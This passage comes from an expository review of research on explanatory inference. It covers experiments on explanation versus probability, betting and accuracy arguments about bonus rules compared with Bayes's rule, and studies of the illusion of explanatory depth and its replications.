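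Their second experiment suggests that people don't simply treat a good explanation as a probable one. In it, 671 students considered problems about single events. One problem involved two urns, one with only white balls and the other with 67% white balls. The first urn always yields a white ball, but drawing one is only weak evidence for that urn, because the other would probably yield one too. Across problems of this kind, students rated the hypothesis about 4.7 out of 7 on questions about explanation, cause and understanding, but only 3.6 on questions about its probability, confirmation and truth. When the evidence proved the hypothesis, as a black ball proves that the mixed urn is in use, the first rating was still about 4.7, while the second rose to 5.6. The experiment doesn't show which kind of judgment influences the other.

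### Accepting a hypothesis or investigating it

A 2018 study by Douven and Patricia Mirabile removed part of the problem by asking different people for the ratings and the beliefs. One group rated how well two explanations accounted for each of six realistic events. A second group rated the probability of each explanation and said whether they accepted the better one as true. The first group's average goodness ratings predicted the second group's acceptance better than the second group's own probability ratings did. People's wish to justify their own answers can't produce this result, but shared background beliefs still could, if they made the same explanation seem both good and true to each group.

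Accepting a hypothesis may also differ from having a high credence in it. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* develops this idea with a case from the philosopher Lara Buchak. Either Jake or Barbara stole your phone, and all you know is that men are ten times more likely than women to steal phones. Your credence that Jake did it should be about 0.91, but Buchak thinks you should not yet believe it. Now suppose men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but the phone holds evidence of a crime by Jake. Your credence might again be 0.91, yet believing that Jake did it now seems justified, because his motive explains why the phone is missing. If people accept hypotheses in this way, the quality of an explanation could affect what they accept without changing their credences.

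The quality of an explanation could also affect which hypotheses people test. In *Explanatory Considerations Guide Pursuit*, Mirabile and Lombrozo told participants about experts who could investigate only one of two hypotheses and asked which, if either, the experts should choose. In Study 1, with 72 people and the events from the 2018 study, each extra point out of 100 for the goodness of the better explanation raised the odds of choosing it by 5.2%. But once the researchers accounted for participants' probability ratings, goodness no longer made a reliable difference. Ratings of goodness and probability were closely correlated (0.73 and 0.78 for the two explanations), which made their effects hard to separate.

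Study 2 was therefore designed to separate goodness from probability. Its 135 participants compared a hypothesis with one cause, such as a single toxin, to a hypothesis with two, and were told that one was "quite probable" and the other "quite improbable". This time, goodness ratings predicted which hypothesis people would investigate even after accounting for probability. Each extra point of rated goodness for the simple explanation raised the odds of choosing it by 7.9%, so ten points roughly doubled them. Probability ratings no longer reliably predicted which one people chose.

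In Study 3, with 875 people, goodness and probability each had an effect after accounting for the other. But when Mirabile and Lombrozo analyzed the simplicity and breadth problems separately, goodness had no reliable effect beyond probability. The two ratings were even more closely related in this study than in the first, so the results are weak evidence about their relative importance. Goodness was a stronger predictor of which hypothesis people believed than of which they would investigate, but that comparison didn't account for probability. The researchers note that people might rate an explanation highly because they have already decided to investigate it.

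### Whether the effect is a mistake

The urns can show how van Fraassen's betting argument works against a rule that rewards good explanations. Suppose that someone plans to use the bonus of 0.1 in the urn game. Before the first draw, a bookmaker offers two bets that are fair by this person's current credences:

- The person sells, for £66.67, a ticket that will pay the bookmaker £100 if the urn is A. If the first ball is white, the sale is void and the money goes back.
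- The person buys, for £2.81, a ticket that pays £5 if the first ball is black.

The person loses money whichever ball comes out. If it is white, the person loses £2.81. If it is black, the second ticket makes a profit of £2.19, but the person's credence in urn A is now about 0.717. A ticket that pays £100 if the urn is A therefore seems fairly priced at £71.70, and the person buys one from the bookmaker. The payouts on the two £100 tickets cancel out, but the person loses £5.03 on them, which leaves a total loss of £2.84.

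In *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning*, Douven (2020) agrees with Maher and Skyrms that benefits elsewhere could outweigh such losses, just as a restaurant meal can be worth its foreseeable cost.

A second argument concerns accuracy, for which the Brier score is a standard measure. It adds up the squared differences between a person's credences and the truth (1 for the true hypothesis, 0 for the others), so lower scores are better. After one black ball, the chance of urn A is two thirds, so a credence of 0.67 has an expected score of 0.444, compared with 0.450 for the bonus rule's 0.72. The difference is small, but any credence other than two thirds does worse on average.

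Douven objects that this argument concerns only how accurate people expect their next update to be, judged by the credences they hold before it. People may care more about reaching the truth quickly. Douven simulated a coin whose probability of heads could be 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, with each value equally likely at the start. For each value, the simulation generated 1,000 sequences of 500 tosses and updated on them using Bayes's rule and a bonus rule with a bonus of 0.05. The bonus rule usually took fewer tosses to give the true value a credence above 0.9. With a coin that always landed heads, the bonus rule took about 14 tosses and Bayes's rule took about 23.

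The bonus can also go to the wrong hypothesis. Ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads only about 25% of the time, so about three times out of four the bonus goes to a wrong value for the coin's bias. The bonus rule had worse average Brier scores for most values of the bias, though the differences were not statistically significant. Douven concludes that the best balance between speed and accuracy depends on the situation, and that the size of the bonus can be adjusted to suit it.

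The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied in 2021 that Douven's measure of speed can favour terrible rules. One such rule applies to drawing balls from an urn of ten, with each ball put back after it is drawn. Someone following the rule ignores the first nine draws and, after the tenth, becomes certain that the urn's contents exactly match the ten balls drawn. That person either reaches the truth early or stays wrong forever, yet by Douven's measure the rule beats both Bayes's rule and the bonus rule.

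Pettigrew also considered simulations in which the bonus rule was more accurate than Bayes's rule in most runs. In those runs it was usually only slightly better, but in the rest it was much worse. Pettigrew compared this to a drug with three equally likely outcomes, two small improvements and one disaster, which few people would take even though it helps most of the time.

Pettigrew's main, more general argument is that, judged by a person's current credences, Bayes's rule is expected to lead to decisions at least as good as those from any other rule, whether the decision is about publishing a treatment or running an experiment. The corresponding result for accuracy covers a series of updates, however much weight the person gives to early or late ones. This answers Douven's complaint that the accuracy argument applies only to the next update. Pettigrew still allows that explanation can influence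 priors and likelihoods.

In the urn game, where the priors and likelihoods are known, a bonus is therefore a mistake for anyone who wants the best average accuracy. This is less clear when people's priors are badly wrong, because the guarantee covers only the accuracy that those priors lead them to expect. People may also misapply Bayes's rule. Douven reports that, in the urn experiment, participants who gave more weight to explanatory considerations tended to have more accurate credences. Conservatism might explain this. If people usually change their credences too little, extra confidence in the better explanation could bring them closer to the correct answer.

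## How well people judge their own understanding

Experiments on the illusion of explanatory depth are only indirect evidence about Lipton's theory, because participants rate how well they understand a zipper or a tax policy instead of comparing hypotheses about it. Someone who overrates their understanding of zippers might still compare rival explanations well. But if people can mistake a vague idea of how something works for a detailed one, they might also overestimate how much understanding a shallow explanation gives them and accept it too readily.

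### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, described the illusion in a 2002 paper, *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out the procedure, which many later researchers have adapted. Participants first learned to use a scale from 1 (shallow understanding) to 7 (expert understanding). One of the training examples was a crossbow, with sample explanations that deserved a 1, a 4 and a 7. Participants then did the following:

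1. They rated how well they understood 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
2. They wrote a detailed, step-by-step explanation of how four of the items work, and rated their understanding of those items again.
3. They answered a question about each item that required knowing its mechanism, and gave a third rating.
4. They read an expert's explanation and rated how well they had understood the item before reading it.
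5. They rated how well they understood the item now.

The question in the third step makes it harder to get by with a vague explanation. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011) used the same steps in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, and asked how pulling the handle of a manual air pump makes air enter the chamber. Someone who has written that "the handle pumps the air" may realize only when asked this that they don't know the answer.

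Rozenblit and Keil found that people rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain the items. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49 for two of the original studies, meaning the average rating fell by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely ratings are spread). If the ratings followed a bell curve, about 69% of the later ratings would be below the earlier average. So the drop is clear, but many people's ratings change little.

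The drop also appeared in students from outside Yale. It was smaller when Rozenblit and Keil warned participants that they would have to explain some of the items. Other researchers have since found the illusion in children and in experts. Körner, Schütz and Petersen found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people in total (*It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, 2024). They had preregistered the studies, recording their plans before collecting the data. They expected feeling powerful to strengthen the illusion, but it had only a small effect.

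Rozenblit and Keil tested whether people are overconfident about everything they know by repeating the experiment with facts, such as the capitals of countries; procedures, such as how to cook pasta; and stories, such as the plots of films. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the drop disappeared for procedures and was much smaller for facts and stories. Rozenblit and Keil concluded that people are particularly overconfident about explanations.

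### Why people might overrate what they can explain

Rozenblit and Keil suggested that explanations are hard to judge partly because they have no obvious end. A person either remembers the capital of Hungary or doesn't, but an explanation of how a zipper works can always go one level deeper. People also rarely have to explain such things in full, so they get little practice at noticing when they can't.

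Another suggestion is that people overrate their understanding of objects whose parts they can see. Someone looking at a bicycle can work out how the pedals turn the back wheel, and may later mistake this ability for knowledge they carry in their head. Rozenblit and Keil found that people initially rated their understanding higher for devices with more visible parts relative to hidden ones. In experiments by the psychologist Rebecca Lawson, most people, including many experts, couldn't correctly draw or identify the positions of a bicycle's pedals, chain and frame. These experiments tested what people know, whereas a fall in ratings only shows that people have changed their opinion of what they know.

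People may also mistake a general grasp of cause and effect for knowledge of the details. In Gaviria and Corredor's example, someone who knows which natural disasters climate change makes more likely may think they understand how greenhouse gases interact with infrared light.

People overrate their understanding of some topics more than others. In a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil, people with university degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. They may have been rating what they thought they ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor had earlier found that people overestimated their understanding more when they thought a topic was more socially desirable to understand. But in their 2024 experiment, 255 students rated their understanding of events in their country's history, and desirability had no direct effect.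 It therefore remains uncertain whether people overrate topics because they think they ought to know them.

Other people's knowledge may also inflate the ratings. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb told participants about invented phenomena. Participants thought they understood the phenomena better when told that scientists understood them and that the scientists' knowledge was accessible, even though there was nothing more the participants could have known.

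The illusion tends to be smaller in people who do well on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which consists of questions with a tempting wrong answer. For example, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. How much do the crackers cost? Many people answer 50 cents, but the correct answer is 25 cents. People who check their first answer to such questions may also check their first impression of how much they understand.

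### Knowing what a device does and knowing how it works

Most people know how to use a zipper and what it is for. If they are thinking of this when they first rate their understanding, a high rating may be accurate. Their rating might then fall because writing an explanation makes them think about the mechanism instead.

Silk-Eglit and Kurtz tested this with 83 students. Some rated their general understanding of each device, as in the original experiment, and others rated how well they understood its physical and mechanical workings. They all then explained how a zipper and a manual air pump work. The more specific instructions made the drop in ratings much smaller for the zipper and eliminated it for the pump.

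Silk-Eglit and Kurtz also suspected that people know more than they manage to write down. They asked some students to list things similar to each device and say how they differed from it, hoping the comparison would help them explain how the device worked. These students' explanations were still shallow, and their ratings fell further than those of students who had only described what the device looked like.

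Zemla and Corral showed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* (2024) that people rate their own understanding lower when they think about mechanisms, even if they don't have to explain anything. In their first experiment, 329 students rated how well they understood 41 devices. About half saw a picture of each device in its usual form, and the others saw its parts, such as a stapler in six pieces or a car with its hood open. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for devices in their usual form and 4.22 for those with their parts showing. Every device except a spray bottle got a lower average rating when its parts were showing.

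A picture of a dismantled stapler might also lower ratings just by making the stapler look complicated, so Zemla and Corral used true-or-false questions instead of pictures in their second experiment. People who answered questions about mechanisms rated their understanding lower than people who answered questions about functions, although nobody told them whether their answers were right.

The first experiment seems to conflict with the finding that devices whose parts are more visible get higher ratings. But those devices also tend to have fewer parts, so they may really be easier to understand. Zemla and Corral avoided this problem by showing the same devices in two ways.

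Confusion between function and mechanism is probably not the whole explanation. Rozenblit and Keil also found the illusion for natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides, which have no function to confuse with their mechanism. The drop seemed somewhat larger for devices, but the difference was just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that the confusion was a small factor.

It is also debatable whether this confusion would make the illusion less real. Zemla and Corral point out that participants in the standard procedure see a detailed example of a mechanical explanation before rating anything. If they still judge their understanding by whether they can use the device, they are mistaken about their own knowledge and haven't just misread the question. But Silk-Eglit and Kurtz used the original training examples, and clearer instructions still shrank the drop in ratings,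 so the training evidently doesn't get everyone to think about mechanisms.

### Explaining one thing and rating another

Researchers usually assume that people lower their ratings because explaining a zipper reveals gaps in what they know about zippers. In 2023, Ethan Meyers and colleagues challenged this assumption in three preregistered experiments with 240, 327 and 264 participants. People who tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, also lowered their ratings for unrelated things they hadn't explained, such as how snow forms, even though writing about zippers can't have revealed gaps in what they knew about snow.

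In two of the experiments, some participants copied out an explanation instead of writing their own. Their ratings of their own understanding also fell, by about half as much, so only about half of the drop after explaining can be attributed to having to produce an explanation. Most earlier experiments had no such comparison group, so the drops they found may overstate the effect of explaining.

Copying a full explanation might lower ratings because people see how much there is to know, or because they use the scale more strictly the second time. Writing may not be essential, since Dan Johnson and colleagues found in 2016 that ratings also fell when people only reflected on how well they could explain something, though less than when they wrote the explanation out.

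Julianne Wilson, in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, considers another possible explanation, regression to the mean. Unusually high or low ratings are partly due to chance, so they tend to be closer to the average when people rate the same things again. But this should raise low ratings as well as lower high ones. It could reduce the average only if the researchers had picked items or people with unusually high initial ratings, so it can't easily explain a general fall in ratings.

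Wilson's own experiments confirm that the effect spreads. Participants explained six devices and then rated their understanding of those six and six others. Wilson had predicted a smaller drop for the devices people hadn't explained, but it turned out to be larger. In a second experiment, part of the drop lasted for a week and extended to devices new to the participants. They seem to have learned something about their knowledge in general, not just about the devices they had tried to explain.

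These results undermine the idea that the fall in someone's rating for zippers measures how much that person had overestimated their knowledge of zippers. They are weaker evidence against the claim that people overrate their understanding of mechanisms. If people had merely become stricter in using the scale, their ratings for procedures should have fallen too, and in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments they didn't. But this comparison may not settle the matter, because people usually succeed in recalling a recipe and often fail to explain a zipper. A better test of general overconfidence would be to have people explain a zipper and then rate how well they know a recipe. If those ratings also fell, failing to explain one thing would seem to make people more modest about all their knowledge.

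### Whether explaining a policy makes people more moderate

Philip Fernbach and colleagues thought the illusion might help sustain extreme political views. In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (2013), they asked people to rate their understanding of policies and their support for them, and then to explain in detail how the policies would work. Afterwards, people rated their understanding lower and took more moderate positions. People who instead listed reasons for their position did not become more moderate. In another experiment, explaining a policy made people less likely to donate to a group that campaigned on it.

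The contrast between the two tasks makes sense because people can give reasons for a policy by appealing to its aims, without thinking about how it would achieve them. Listing reasons is also closer to the tasks in which explaining why a hypothesis might be true raised people's confidence in it.

Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio ran three preregistered replications of these findings, published in 2021. Explaining a policy again lowered people's ratings of how well they understood it, but didn't make their positions more moderate. The illusion therefore seems to extend to policies, but the claim that exposing it reduces extremism now has little support. People may favour a policy because they share its goals or trust the party behind it, and discovering that they can't explain how the policy works gives them no reason to reconsider the goals or the party.

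The failed replications are a reason not to treat self-rated understanding as a measure of belief in studies of inference. If people's opinions depended on their sense of understanding, weakening that sense should have changed the opinions. However, these opinions were about policies, and supporting a policy is not the same as believing a factual hypothesis.

### Irrelevant scientific detail

Experiments on irrelevant detail test more directly which explanations people prefer, because participants rate explanations written by someone else. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each with either a good explanation or a bad one that mostly restated the finding. Some versions also mentioned brain research that added nothing to the explanation. People without training in neuroscience and students taking a neuroscience course found the bad explanations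 more satisfying when they included this material, but experts didn't.

Weisberg and others later proposed that the appeal of neuroscience is part of a broader "reductive allure" effect, in which people prefer explanations that refer to a more basic science. For example, people might prefer an account of a biological process that includes irrelevant chemistry. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, looked for the effect in three preregistered online experiments, with materials and procedures similar or identical to the original ones, and didn't find it in any. They suggest that the effect may be weaker than researchers had thought, and may be changing over time.

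The original result could have been correct when it was published, if readers have since become more used to scientific jargon or more suspicious of it. But it no longer seems safe to assume that adding an irrelevant sentence of chemistry makes an explanation more satisfying. Even a reliable effect would be limited evidence about belief, since Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that people can call an explanation satisfying without thinking it much more probable.

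Pictures and videos may inflate people's sense of understanding more than text does. Zemla and Corral describe a study in which people thought they understood neuroscience findings better when they saw images of brain activity than when they saw the same information in a bar graph. In another study, people who watched a video of a pilot landing a plane became more confident that they could land one safely themselves, though a professional pilot called the video "100% useless". Both results are consistent with the idea that people can feel they have learned something when they haven't.

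Irrelevant details can also make people learn less. In one experiment, some students heard a lecture on how lightning forms, and others heard the same lecture with interesting additions, such as how many Americans lightning kills each year. Those who heard the additions remembered less about how lightning forms.

### Whether scientists share the illusion

The philosopher Petri Ylikoski argues in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) that scientists may be subject to the same illusion. He distinguishes understanding from the sense of understanding and uses Keil's experiments to show that the two often don't match. If scientists rely on that sense when they decide that a theory explains something, they could stop looking for a better explanation too soon.

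*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay in an exchange published in 2026, discusses the illusion of explanatory depth among other errors. It suggests that people may think they know whatever they can easily get from a search engine or an AI, so easier access to information will strengthen the illusion. This fits Sloman and Rabb's finding that people feel they understand more when they can access experts' knowledge.

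In the reply *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) questions whether scientists in general suffer from such illusions. Most events have many causes, so every scientific explanation leaves something out. Scientists who treat their explanations as provisional know this, and an incomplete explanation is an illusion only if someone thinks it is more complete than it is. Heck recommends preregistration and formal models to expose such mistakes. A scientist who has to write a theory as equations may find that a step is missing, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did when they tried to write down how a zipper works.
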